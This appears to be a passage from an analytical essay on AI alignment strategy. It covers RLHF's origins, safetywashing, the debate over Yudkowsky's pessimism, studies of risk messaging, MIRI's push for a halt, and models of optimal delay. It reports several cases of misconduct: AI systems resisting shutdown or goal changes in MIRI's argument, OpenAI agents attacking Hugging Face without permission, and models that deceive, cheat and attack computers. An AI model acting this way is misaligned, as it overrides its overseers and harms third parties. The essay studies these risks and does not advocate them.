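Christiano's 2015 grant was for a related idea, a system that would behave as a human overseer would want without needing the overseer for every decision. In 2017 he and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used human comparisons to train simulated robots. OpenAI later applied the method to language models, and in 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion weights, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The method made models more polite and obedient, but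 also far easier to sell. Christiano has argued that companies would soon have found something similar anyway, and that researchers needed this simple method before they could study better ones. Both claims are plausible, but it's hard to check what would have happened without his work.

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues combined the scores of dozens of language models on ordinary tests of ability into a single number for each model, then checked how closely scores on various safety tests followed it. Many followed it very closely, including those on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. Others did not, and more able models did worse on a test of hazardous knowledge because they had more of it.

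The correlation between general ability and safety scores matters when judging claims of progress. If a 10-point gain in general ability usually raises a safety score by 8 points, a training method that raises ability by 10 points and the safety score by 9 has added only 1 point beyond the usual gain. A method that raises the safety score by 9 points without changing ability has added all 9. A truthful model is safer in one respect even if its truthfulness came from general ability. But companies already pay for general ability, so a safety grant that funds more of it hardly changes the chance of a good outcome and may bring dangerous systems sooner.

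A grant's label alone does not show whether it paid for safety or capability research. The Alignment Project is funding Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford to study a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution. They plan to test whether the method lets developers steer a model towards safer behaviour, and whether a related change makes training faster and improves performance. If the steering fails but the speed-up works, an alignment fund will have paid for capability research, even though nobody misled anyone.

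## Whether pessimism about alignment discourages work on it

For about twenty years, Yudkowsky had argued that Friendly AI was so hard that people should start work on it at once. On 1 April 2022 he announced on LessWrong that MIRI had a new strategy, "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment "or even try very hard", and that since survival was out of reach, people should help humanity die with slightly more dignity. Hundreds of comments followed, and some readers feared that he would drive away the researchers he had spent years attracting.

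### What Yudkowsky claimed and advised

His pessimism was partly technical. MIRI had not solved alignment, and he gave Paul Christiano's schemes no chance of working in time. He thought Chris Olah's research on what happens inside neural networks might at best let somebody warn that a system was possibly planning to deceive its makers. He also expected managers to ignore such a warning, because it would be uncertain and rival companies would be close behind. He wrote that even if the more careful companies held back, another would destroy the world perhaps a year later.

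The date left some readers unsure whether Yudkowsky meant it. A colleague at MIRI explained in the comments, with Yudkowsky's approval, that only the title and the last answer were jokes. MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk, and its researchers did not all share Yudkowsky's view. In a survey a year earlier, five of them gave estimates of the chance of disaster that ranged from 66% to 98%.

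Yudkowsky measured dignity by humanity's log odds of survival. The odds are the chance of survival divided by the chance of extinction, and each doubling adds one unit, or bit, of dignity.

| Chance of survival before | Chance after one more bit | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.01 |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 33.3% | 50% | 16.7 |

Measuring progress in bits of dignity, each of which doubles the odds of survival, gives people something to aim for when the gain in probability is too small to care about. It also ranks projects correctly for someone who is sure how bad the situation is, because the project that raises the odds most also raises the probability most. It misleads someone who isn't sure. Suppose the chance of survival is equally likely to be 0.01% or 33.3%. A project that adds one bit only in the better case raises the overall chance of survival over a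 thousand times as much as one that adds a bit only in the worse case, even though both have the same expected dignity.

Yudkowsky distrusted reasoning of this kind. He warned readers not to act as if a favourable assumption were true merely because everyone would be dead otherwise, since people who do this rarely stop at one assumption. If a plan relies on five independent assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is about 0.03%. This is good advice about plans, but one can follow it and still prioritise work that helps in the less hopeless cases.

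He also told readers to speak plainly about the danger, without panicking in public or lying to keep others calm, and to avoid extreme or unethical schemes, which he thought would fail anyway. He urged them to keep doing work that would leave humanity better placed if he turned out to be wrong in some helpful way. But he had dismissed nearly every existing approach, and one reader complained that it was hard to tell what other researchers should do instead. His colleague suggested looking for new approaches, finding ways to understand current models, and building skilled teams that could exploit a breakthrough if one came.

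Yudkowsky wrote that he had fought hardest when survival seemed about 50% likely, had partly burned himself out, and was now taking some time off and "trying a little less hard". By his own measure this made sense, because a given improvement in the log odds adds most to the chance of survival when that chance is near 50%. He is at least one researcher who worked less on the problem after coming to think it nearly hopeless, though exhaustion was part of the reason.

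### Above 5% and below 95%

Three weeks later, a more optimistic LessWrong user replied in *Reflections on My Own Missing Mood*. The writer accepted that the risk was serious but could not feel that the world was doomed, and so relied on more worried people to create momentum for a solution. Those people were now announcing that the problem was virtually unsolvable.

The essay's main argument was that many crises compete for attention, so people sensibly ignore those that are unlikely to happen or that they can't prevent. The writer concluded that anyone who wants the public, or clever people working on AI, to take alignment seriously should give them the impression that the chance of doom is above 5% if nobody acts and below 95% if people do. The writer did not ask anyone to lie, and had no answer for pessimists who really put the risk above 95% even with action, but thought the others should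 stop sounding more hopeless than they were.

The two thresholds fail as a rule for deciding what to work on, because the value of work depends on how much it changes the risk. The following figures are invented.

| Problem | Risk if nobody acts | Risk if people act | Passes both tests? | Reduction (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 49.9% | Yes | 0.1 |
| B | 99% | 96% | No | 3 |
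| C | 4% | 1% | No | 3 |

If the stakes and the cost are equal, B and C each deserve thirty times as much effort as A. The essay ends with the observation that even a fraction of a percentage point is worth trillions of lives, which is hard to reconcile with ignoring B.

The thresholds are more plausible as a description of how people behave. A minister with forty problems to handle will probably drop the ones that experts call hopeless, without working out the expected value of each. But two of the five MIRI researchers in the survey put the chance of disaster at 96% and 98%, and they were still working on alignment. They may be unusual, since people discouraged by such numbers would have left MIRI or never joined it.

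### Evidence before morale

The first commenter answered with a maxim popular on LessWrong: if these paths are viable, I want to believe that they are, and if they aren't, I want to believe that they aren't. The commenter added that optimists often had not read the arguments against their suggestions, and that "Reality does not owe us a reason for optimism". Another reader thought that people who adjust what they say for public relations soon start to think less clearly.

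This is right about beliefs, because if researchers shade their estimates to keep up morale, a funder who hears "90%" can't tell whether they mean 90% or 99%, and the difference may decide which projects are worth funding. But the essay mainly argued that pessimists shouldn't exaggerate, and a reader who values accuracy should agree. Someone who believes disaster is 80% likely misleads people as much by presenting it as certain as by presenting it as 50% likely.

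Pessimism about a particular approach can also be useful. One commenter pointed out that a researcher who learns an approach is hopeless can spend the time on something better. The commenter also listed three risks: the critic may be overconfident, a wrong idea may contain something useful, and a few researchers may get so discouraged that they quit. Minsky and Papert's mistaken guess about deeper networks is an example of overconfidence, and most of the researchers who could have tested it had left.

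Pessimism about an approach helps only if researchers have a better one to turn to. A critic who rejects one approach out of ten leaves them nine others, but if he rejects all ten, as Yudkowsky nearly did, they have to invent a new one or leave the field. The field may need a new approach, but few people can invent one, and a young researcher looking for a first project probably can't.

### Many attempts or a few well-chosen ones

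The essay also called for a "shotgun approach", with people trying political, legal, economic and technical solutions at once. The writer listed about twenty ideas that optimists tend to suggest, from regulation to tools that detect deception, and accused pessimists of talking themselves into dismissing every one. In the comments, the writer gave climate policy as an example. Campaigners mostly failed to get the carbon taxes they wanted but, in the writer's view, their work still led to the public support that helped make solar power cheap.

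A reader replied that this depends on how hard the problem is. If it is five times as hard as one might reasonably hope, a shotgun may work, but if it is a hundred thousand times as hard, "we want a laser". Suppose a hundred independent attempts each have a 2% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 87%. If the problem is five times harder, so that each attempt has a 0.4% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is still 33%. If it is a hundred thousand times harder, that chance falls to 0.002%, and even ten times as many attempts would raise it to only 0.02%. If someone could reliably discard 99.9% of the hopeless ideas in advance, a hundred attempts chosen from the remainder would have about a 2% chance.

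The weak point is the word "reliably", because nobody has solved alignment for a superintelligence and so nobody has a record of picking the approaches that work. A strict judge with poor judgment will discard the good idea along with the bad ones. The reader allowed for this by suggesting that people use the shotgun to find promising directions and then the laser. The essay's writer agreed that the field needs both.

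Trying every approach, even those with little chance of success, can also make the situation worse. Another reader worried that public pressure might slow only the companies that care about public opinion, which are probably the more careful ones, and let a reckless competitor take the lead.

### What slow progress shows about a young field

Others objected that the pessimists had concluded too much from the lack of progress. Few people had worked on alignment by 2022, whereas most major scientific problems have taken thousands of researchers decades. Researchers are also bad at judging how close they are to a solution. Wilbur Wright thought powered flight was fifty years away, and he flew about two years later.

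The objection is right that the failure to solve alignment so far is weak evidence that it can't be solved. Suppose someone thinks alignment is equally likely to be solvable with a large effort or practically unsolvable. If all the work up to 2022 had only a 10% chance of solving a solvable problem, its failure should lower that person's confidence that the problem is solvable from 50% to 47%. If the work had been extensive enough to have a 90% chance, its failure should lower that confidence to 9%. The actual work, done by a few hundred people over a few years, is much closer to the first case.

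Critics replied that the number of people is a poor measure of effort. Experienced researchers complained that newcomers took up much of their time, and most newcomers joined an existing line of research instead of starting one. If a thousand people all follow the same few ideas, their failure is weak evidence about whether other ideas would work, but having so many people does not bring a solution much closer either.

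The argument also doesn't address Yudkowsky's older claim that people face a deadline and may get only one attempt. A problem that could be solved in fifty years can still kill everyone if the deadline is in ten. The field's youth is a good reason to doubt anyone who is certain of failure, but it doesn't give researchers more time.

### How AI researchers rated the problem in 2023

The debate on LessWrong contained hardly any data on whether difficulty puts people off. A survey from autumn 2023, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, gives some idea of how AI researchers weigh difficulty against importance. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) received answers from 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI venues, about 15% of those they contacted. They summarised Stuart Russell's version of the alignment problem, that with advanced AI "you get exactly what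 you ask for, not what you want", and asked how important the problem was, how hard it was, and how valuable it was to work on today.

Fifty-seven per cent of respondents thought alignment was harder or much harder than other problems in AI, and 54% called it very important or among the most important problems in the field. Yet respondents did not generally think working on it was more valuable than working on other problems. This is roughly what one would expect if people judge the value of work by multiplying a problem's importance by the chance of making a difference, and think great difficulty makes that chance small.

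But respondents may have had other reasons. The question was about the value of working on alignment "today", so someone who expected human-level AI in 2060 could think the problem important and hard but too early to work on. The published percentages also don't show whether the people who called the problem hard were the ones who thought the work less valuable. In answer to another question, 70% wanted society to give safety research a higher priority, so difficulty had not turned most of them against such research in general. Grace and colleagues defined safety research broadly in that question, to include policy, making models easier to interpret and, for some respondents, reducing bias. Researchers may have been more willing to support work with a clear next step than work on the alignment problem as a whole.

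The survey also casts doubt on the lower of the two thresholds. About 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction, so most were at or above the level at which the essay expects people to act. They still did not rate alignment work above other work, so believing that a disaster is fairly likely is apparently not enough to make people think they should work on preventing it.

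### Gloomy messages about climate change

Climate researchers have studied the gap between worry and action for longer. According to *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, a test of 17 psychological strategies, about 72% of Americans and 85% of people worldwide believe the climate is changing, but many do nothing about it.

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest relevant experiment, which tested eleven interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One presented the consequences of climate change in a grim style to induce negative emotions. Others made the threat seem closer to home or had participants write a letter to someone in a future generation.

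Vlasceanu and colleagues measured four outcomes. *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide*, a companion analysis of 60 of the countries, describes three of them. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they believed statements such as that climate change is a global emergency. They also rated their support for nine policies, including higher carbon taxes. They could then choose to do a tedious task, searching through numbers for a particular pattern, to have trees planted. The fourth outcome was whether people were willing to share information about climate change. The control group read a literary passage instead of receiving an intervention.

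| Outcome | Most effective intervention | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Making the threat seem closer | +2.3% |
| Support for policies | Writing to someone in a future generation | +2.6% |
| Willingness to share information | The grim message | +12.1% |
| Effort on the tree-planting task | None | No intervention increased it, and several reduced it |

The grim message was by far the best way to get people to talk about the problem, but it did not get them to work harder on it. Vlasceanu and colleagues found that several interventions reduced the amount of work people did, so gloom alone can't explain the decline. Participants who had just completed a long exercise may have had less patience for a boring one.

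Only part of this transfers to alignment. Members of the public who spend a few minutes on an online task are very different from a mathematician choosing what to work on for the next ten years. The grim message was also about how bad climate change would be, which is closer to a warning that AI is dangerous than to Yudkowsky's message that there was little anyone could do. The experiment does give a reason not to judge a message's success by how much people discuss it, and "Death with Dignity" was discussed a great deal.

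### Messages about the risks of AI

Experiments on AI messages have so far mostly measured opinions. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed 10,800 people headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, as a source of present harms such as bias, or as a benefit. The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which already worried them more. Critics of talk about extinction had predicted that it would draw attention away from present harms, but at least among the public, concern about one kind of risk does not seem to reduce concern about the other.

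A result in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (June 2026) is closer to the essay's argument. One group of participants answered questions before and after reading a "Doomsday packet" of texts about AI risk. Afterwards, they viewed AI's effect on society less favorably and were less confident that people can test AI systems for safety. The data were about 37 times more probable if that confidence had changed than if it hadn't, which is strong evidence of a change but does not show how large it was. Their views on how much responsibility users and developers bear hardly changed.

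The fall in confidence matters because testing is one of the main things people can do about the risk. A text that makes the danger look bigger and the remedy look weaker can therefore push readers over the essay's first threshold and towards its second at the same time. This doesn't settle what readers would do, since someone who loses faith in safety tests might lose interest or might want to pay for better ones.

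For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience of a talk at Harvard in March 2026, before and after it took place. Soares, the president of MIRI, summarised *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky, and Kestin, a Harvard physicist, gave counterarguments. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from about 50% to about 70%. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. The message was very bleak, and the book's title sounds like a certainty, but the talk made people more inclined to call for action.

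The wording of the question limits what this shows about despair. Kestin and Soares asked for the risk if companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", not how much intervention would help, so the answers don't show whether the talk left the audience more or less hopeful about acting. There was no comparison group, the audience had chosen to come, and people who have just heard a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him. People who knew little about the subject changed their estimates most. Nine of the fifteen raised them and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

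Experts' views on AI risk generally seem hard to change. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI researchers and engineers to rate nine statements about risk before and after reading a short text. He randomly assigned each person a warning by Russell, Bill Joy or the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article that did not mention extinction. The readings had no clear effect on how concerned people were. With fewer than thirty people per text, he could have missed a modest effect but would probably have seen a large one.

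Field also found that 77% of his respondents thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and that only 17% thought safety work often slows progress and wastes time. The least concerned tended to know least about the field. A third had never heard of the alignment problem or knew only the name. People who have barely heard of a problem can't be discouraged by its difficulty, so if Field's respondents are typical, ignorance of the problem may keep more AI researchers away from alignment than pessimism does.

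### The researchers themselves

None of these studies followed people who were already working on alignment, or were about to start, to see whether they stayed. The evidence about them is mostly anecdotal and mixed. Jeffrey Ladish, in the comments on his reply to Yudkowsky, *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, reported that a leading alignment researcher had told him of losing motivation because of Yudkowsky's constant message that every plan would fail. Ladish was sure the effect was real but unsure how big it was. In the comments on Yudkowsky's own post, one reader wrote that it had reduced them to tears, and another wrote that realising nobody had a solution had finally convinced them to try to solve alignment.

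Ladish accepted Yudkowsky's estimate of the odds for the sake of argument and objected only to the slogan "dying with dignity", which made him think of a patient who has stopped fighting. He preferred "playing to your outs", an expression from the card game Magic. A player who is losing badly works out which cards could still win the game, the "outs", and plays as if one of them will come, even if that is unlikely. Ladish thought the expression described the same strategy as Yudkowsky's slogan but would motivate more people.

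Ladish's readers pointed out that a Magic player knows which cards are in the deck, whereas nobody knows what could still save the world. Someone who believes that only one way to win remains may take terrible risks for it and ruin other ways they hadn't noticed. One reader added that it is much easier to think of a plan that does great damage than one that solves the problem, so a motivating slogan does harm if it inspires even a few dangerous plans. This is a serious drawback, and Yudkowsky's gloomier wording probably does encourage more caution. But Ladish worried that too few people were looking for good plans at all, and a slogan that makes them stop looking doesn't help with that.

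The closest measure of this effect is the size of the field, which roughly doubled in the three years after Yudkowsky called the work hopeless. His post evidently did not stop the field from growing, but it may still have driven some people away. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 brought in so many newcomers that a few dozen departures would hardly show in the total. A survey asking people why they left alignment, or decided against joining, would be more informative than another count of those who stayed.

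Some pessimists who gave up on technical research kept working on the problem in other ways. MIRI moved most of its effort from alignment research to a campaign to halt the development of more powerful AI. This shift would lower a count of alignment researchers, although the people involved were still trying to prevent the same disaster.

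## Difficulty as a reason to stop or slow AI development

MIRI campaigns for a halt to AI development on the premise that making AI safe is very hard, which was once its reason for doing research. A reader of MIRI (2024), which announced the new strategy, summarized the reasoning: "If we can't speed up alignment work, we have to slow down capabilities work."

The harder alignment is, the longer a slowdown has to last. Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence is five years away. If alignment needs three more years of research, nobody has to slow down. If it needs eight, a three-year delay is enough. If it needs a hundred, people must stop for generations or find a much faster way to do the research. Disagreement about how long alignment will take explains much of why some people want an extra year or two and others want a ban with no end date.

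### MIRI turns from research to policy

Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, announced in January 2024 that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research, a change MIRI had made during 2023. Soares had written in 2020 that MIRI's latest research programme had "largely failed", and MIRI had spent two years looking for a better plan without finding one. It now thought it very unlikely that alignment researchers anywhere would make progress fast enough to prevent human extinction.

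Before ChatGPT, MIRI had considered a worldwide agreement even less likely than a technical solution, so this pessimism alone would not have led it into politics. In 2008 Yudkowsky had judged changing world politics vastly harder than raising a hundred million dollars for a good team. The public reaction to ChatGPT changed MIRI's estimate. When Yudkowsky called for a worldwide moratorium in *TIME*, many readers without a technical background took him seriously. At a US Senate forum, the majority leader opened by asking the guests for their probability of doom.

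MIRI still thought that its policy work was "very unlikely to save us", but more likely to than any other plan. This is a sound way to choose, because even when a plan will probably fail, its value depends on how much it raises the chance of survival.

MIRI wanted governments to halt progress towards AI smarter than people until human understanding had changed drastically. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) proposes a halt lasting "a very long time". If governments refused, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project later. In May, MIRI (2024) said its objective was to shut down the development of the most advanced systems worldwide, though it also said that giving up superintelligence for ever would be an enormous tragedy.

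MIRI's Lisa Thiergart disagreed in a footnote to the announcement. She wrote that research was still what MIRI did best and that it should do more experiments. She thought regulators and AI companies lacked solid technical arguments about the risk more than philosophical ones. She had a good point, since a government that wants to enforce a halt needs to know which systems to forbid and how to measure them.

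### From difficulty to a ban

Yudkowsky and Soares presented the argument to the general public in their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI's *The Problem*, a shorter introduction written independently of the book, makes a similar case step by step.

The argument begins with the claim that AI will not stop at the human level, because computers have usually far surpassed people soon after matching them at a task. An AI that can complete long, difficult projects must also keep pursuing an objective when something gets in its way. The chess program Stockfish, for example, changes its plan after every surprise but keeps playing to win. For a much more general system, people who try to switch it off or change its goal would be obstacles too. Even without a survival instinct, the system would resist them, because it is more likely to reach its goal if it keeps running.

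This would be harmless if developers could give the system the right goal, but MIRI thinks they are nowhere near being able to. As Yudkowsky had argued against Hibbard, many different goals can fit the same training. MIRI compares this with evolution, which selected people only for passing on their genes but gave them a taste for sugar and fat. That taste once led them to nutritious food and now leads them to junk food. A superintelligence might similarly pursue something that matched its developers' wishes only in training. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments don't intervene.

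MIRI treats the difficulty as a reason for a ban because it expects people to get only one try. It thinks some of the problems will appear only in systems that are already too powerful to correct. In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't reach to repair after launch.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) summarises the remedy proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares as a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure for it and research into better algorithms. The ban has to cover algorithms because more efficient ones let people build the same system with fewer chips. The treaty would have no end date, although they want somebody to build superintelligence eventually, perhaps after genetic engineering has produced people clever enough to do it safely. Support for some kind of halt extends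 well beyond MIRI. More than 50,000 people signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a moratorium on superintelligence, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*.

If an attempt at superintelligence has a more than 90% chance of killing everyone, almost any enforceable ban is better than letting companies continue. The weak points of this argument are the 90% estimate, which is the judgment of a few people, and the assumption that a ban could be enforced. Banning research into algorithms would be especially hard, since that research needs only a few people and ordinary computers.

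### Taking a hard problem in steps

Several reviewers of the book accepted that alignment is hard but rejected the idea that developers will get only one try. The philosopher William MacAskill objected to the comparison with evolution because natural selection had no goal of producing creatures that would care about their genes in unfamiliar surroundings. Developers do try to make their systems behave well in new situations, and they can test whether they have succeeded. Clara Collier, reviewing the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, wrote that its argument depends heavily on a sudden jump in ability, which it does little to support. If AI improves gradually, researchers can find faults in one generation of systems and correct them before the next.

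The hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is evidence for both sides. The agents attacked a company they had no permission to access, so their training had failed. But nobody was hurt, the economic damage was minimal, and investigators could study what had gone wrong. A step-by-step approach needs failures of this kind, but it works only while they stay small, and nobody knows at what level of ability they will become large.

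Another reader of MIRI's announcement replied that perhaps ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, and that many of them shared the same assumptions. Physicists in the late nineteenth century spent decades looking for the ether, the substance they thought carried light, until Einstein dropped the assumption behind it and the problem went away. The reader feared that a "miasma of generalized hopelessness" would stop people from trying to question assumptions in alignment in a similar way. This is a reason to keep funding unusual research during a campaign for a halt, but it doesn't count against the halt, which would give the people doing that research more time.

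Another worry was that MIRI could lose credibility by relying on the claim that alignment is extremely hard. If researchers then seemed to make progress, governments might ignore MIRI's other warnings, even if the progress was an illusion. One defender of MIRI answered that if the progress was real, people should trust MIRI less. He added that he would be much less keen on government intervention if he thought alignment could be solved in time.

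### Can anyone solve alignment?

MIRI wants AI development to stop until somebody solves alignment. Gerrit Großmann, of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, says that development may then never resume (*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, 2026). He argues that human values conflict and change, so alignment has no fixed target. Even with a fixed target, he argues, the problem is not "solvable", meaning that nobody can reliably build or certify a system that will meet the target in all the open-ended conditions of real use. He accepts that people can meet narrow, well-specified targets under restricted conditions.

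Some of his support comes from the theory of computation. A perfect checker could tell, for any program, whether it will ever do harm. For any harmless calculation, someone could write a program that runs the calculation and then does something harmful. The checker's answer would reveal whether the calculation ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine this for every calculation, so the perfect checker can't exist. In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used a similar argument to show that nobody can build a general procedure for containing a superintelligence.

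For a neural network of fixed size, a complete check is possible in principle but may take far too long. In a common type of network, each unit is either active or inactive, so 300 units have up to 2^300 (about 2 × 10^90) combinations of active and inactive units. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so every known method takes exponentially long in the worst case.

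Großmann also cites results on the alternatives to checking. Sarah Ball and colleagues proved that some harmful requests can be disguised so well that no efficient filter can tell them from innocent ones. The problem with training is that developers reward a measurable stand-in for what they want. Leo Gao and colleagues found in experiments that optimising the stand-in harder improved the real result at first, then made it worse.

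These results rule out a universal guarantee, but particular systems can still be made safer. Despite Turing's proof, anyone can see that a program that counts to ten will finish. Katz and colleagues, in the same paper as their discouraging theorem, verified safety properties of 300-unit networks designed to stop drones from colliding. A checker can also reject any program it can't prove safe. It will then reject some safe programs, but it will never approve a harmful one. However, an agent limited to pre-approved actions can do much less for its owner.

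Großmann's more practical argument is that rare failures become likely over many uses. If a system fails disastrously once in a million uses on average, the chance of at least one disaster in a million uses is 63%. This is a good reason to distrust a system that has merely done well in tests, and also to fund safety research, because making the failures ten times rarer would cut that chance to under 10%.

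He also argues that AI systems that behave well individually can behave badly as a group. In one experiment he cites, teams of AI agents achieved business goals better than single agents but did worse by ethical standards. He concludes that waiting for a solution to alignment may delay measures that people need now, and that resources should go into reducing harm from AI and making institutions more resilient. For example, an office that accepts public comments should prepare for AI systems that can submit thousands of them. He wants alignment research to complement such measures.

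Großmann is right that nobody should treat alignment as a one-time certification. But his standard of guaranteed safety in all conditions is too strict for deciding how to spend money. No law or institution can meet it either, and he doesn't estimate how much an extra million dollars spent on institutions or on alignment would reduce the risk. His argument most weakens the case for a ban that ends only when somebody has proof of safety. A government could avoid this problem by setting a level of risk at which development may resume.

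### An extra year or two

Some employees of AI companies have asked for much less than a ban. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 of them warned that companies might soon automate AI research and that AI could then advance beyond people's ability to understand and control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of AI development. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported this for CNN as a call to slow down. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave a more accurate reading in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, stressing that the employees wanted to be able to slow down later and had not asked anyone to do so yet.

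This wording allowed people to sign even if they disagreed about nearly everything else. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, a signatory at Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a planned response to a panicked one.

The employees wanted governments involved because the companies are in what Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes as a prisoner's dilemma. Two rivals may both prefer a joint slowdown to a race. But a company that slows down alone loses its customers to the other, so both race. An agreement can hold if each side can quickly detect the other's cheating, because a company that could cheat for only two weeks before its rival noticed would gain very little.

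Dario Amodei, by then chief executive of Anthropic, based his proposal on this kind of checking. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down because AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee, and Anthropic promised to allow this whatever its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on standards and limits, and finally governments would seek agreement with countries such as China.

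Amodei thought "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, because nobody could have used the time well. He wrote that studying the alignment of that year's models was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But current models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers can learn from them how such behaviour arises and how to prevent it. This is a reasonable explanation of why a company that raced for years now wants to slow down, although a joint slowdown would also suit a company that is already ahead.

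That November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable" in the sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and proposed principles for legislation. Under one of them, a company that developed a much more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimated the effect of the waiting period in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He projected that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day version would cause delays of about two and four weeks, respectively, if the company kept to it throughout. These model results are uncertain, but they suggest that the waiting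 period would provide only a small part of the year or two that Amodei wants. He would need much tighter limits to get the rest.

Lifland also thought a year or two would not be enough. He expected reducing the risk to a very low level to take many years, and wanted companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. Mowshowitz complained that Amodei mostly just asserts that careful work can make the risk very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed that today's safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but did not think they would be enough for superintelligence.

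### How long is it worth waiting?

If a successful superintelligence would save lives, delaying it means more deaths. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and he expects superintelligence to cure diseases and reverse ageing. In "Astronomical Waste" he counted future generations and concluded that safety matters far more than speed, but in the 2026 paper he considers only the interests of people already alive.

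He assumes that they have 40 years left on average. With superintelligent medicine, they would die at the rate of healthy 20-year-olds today, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence kills everyone with probability x, an immediate launch increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%.

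But people can also wait while safety research lowers the risk. Suppose the risk is 50% and research cuts it by a tenth each year. After one year it is 45%, but about 2.5% of people will have died in the meantime. A person's chance of reaching the new era is then 0.975 × 0.55, or 53.6%, compared with 50% for an immediate launch, so waiting is worthwhile. If the risk is down to 10%, another year reduces it to 9%, but the person's chance falls from 90% to 0.975 × 0.91, or 88.7%, so it is better to launch.

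More exactly, let P₀ be the risk today and g the rate at which it falls, so that after T years it is P₀e^(−gT). Life expectancy with a launch after T years is

V(T) = 40 × (1 − e^(−T/40)) + 1,400 × e^(−T/40) × (1 − P₀e^(−gT))

The first term is the time people can expect to live before the launch, and the second is the time after it. V is greatest when the risk has fallen to 34/(35 + 1,400g). The table gives the results for two starting risks.

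| Fall in risk each year | Launch when the risk reaches | Best delay from 50% | Best delay from 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | 31 years |
| 5% | 32% | 8.8 years | 21 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years | 15 years |
| 20% | 10% | 7.3 years | 10 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

If the starting risk is 50%, the best delay is longest when progress in reducing it is fairly slow. Very fast research provides most of the benefit after a short wait, while very slow research means that people die waiting for little improvement. Bostrom finds the same pattern. Amodei's delay of a year or two is consistent with a starting risk of about 15% that halves every year, which makes the best delay 2.1 years. Someone who shares MIRI's estimate of the danger and expects slow progress would wait for decades.

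The model overstates the harm of a short delay because it uses a death rate of 2.5% a year. The actual rate is less than 0.8%, with 62 million deaths a year in a population of about 8.2 billion. With a constant death rate of 0.8%, the best delay in the 10% row, starting from 50%, would be about 19 years instead of 9.4. The true figure lies between the two because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, although most have many years before their own risk becomes high.

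Counting future generations lengthens the best delay further. The relevant downside of waiting is then the chance that some other disaster destroys humanity first. If that chance is 0.1% a year, and research again cuts a 50% risk from AI by a tenth each year, the best delay is about 38 years. Even so, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concludes, surprisingly, that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole.

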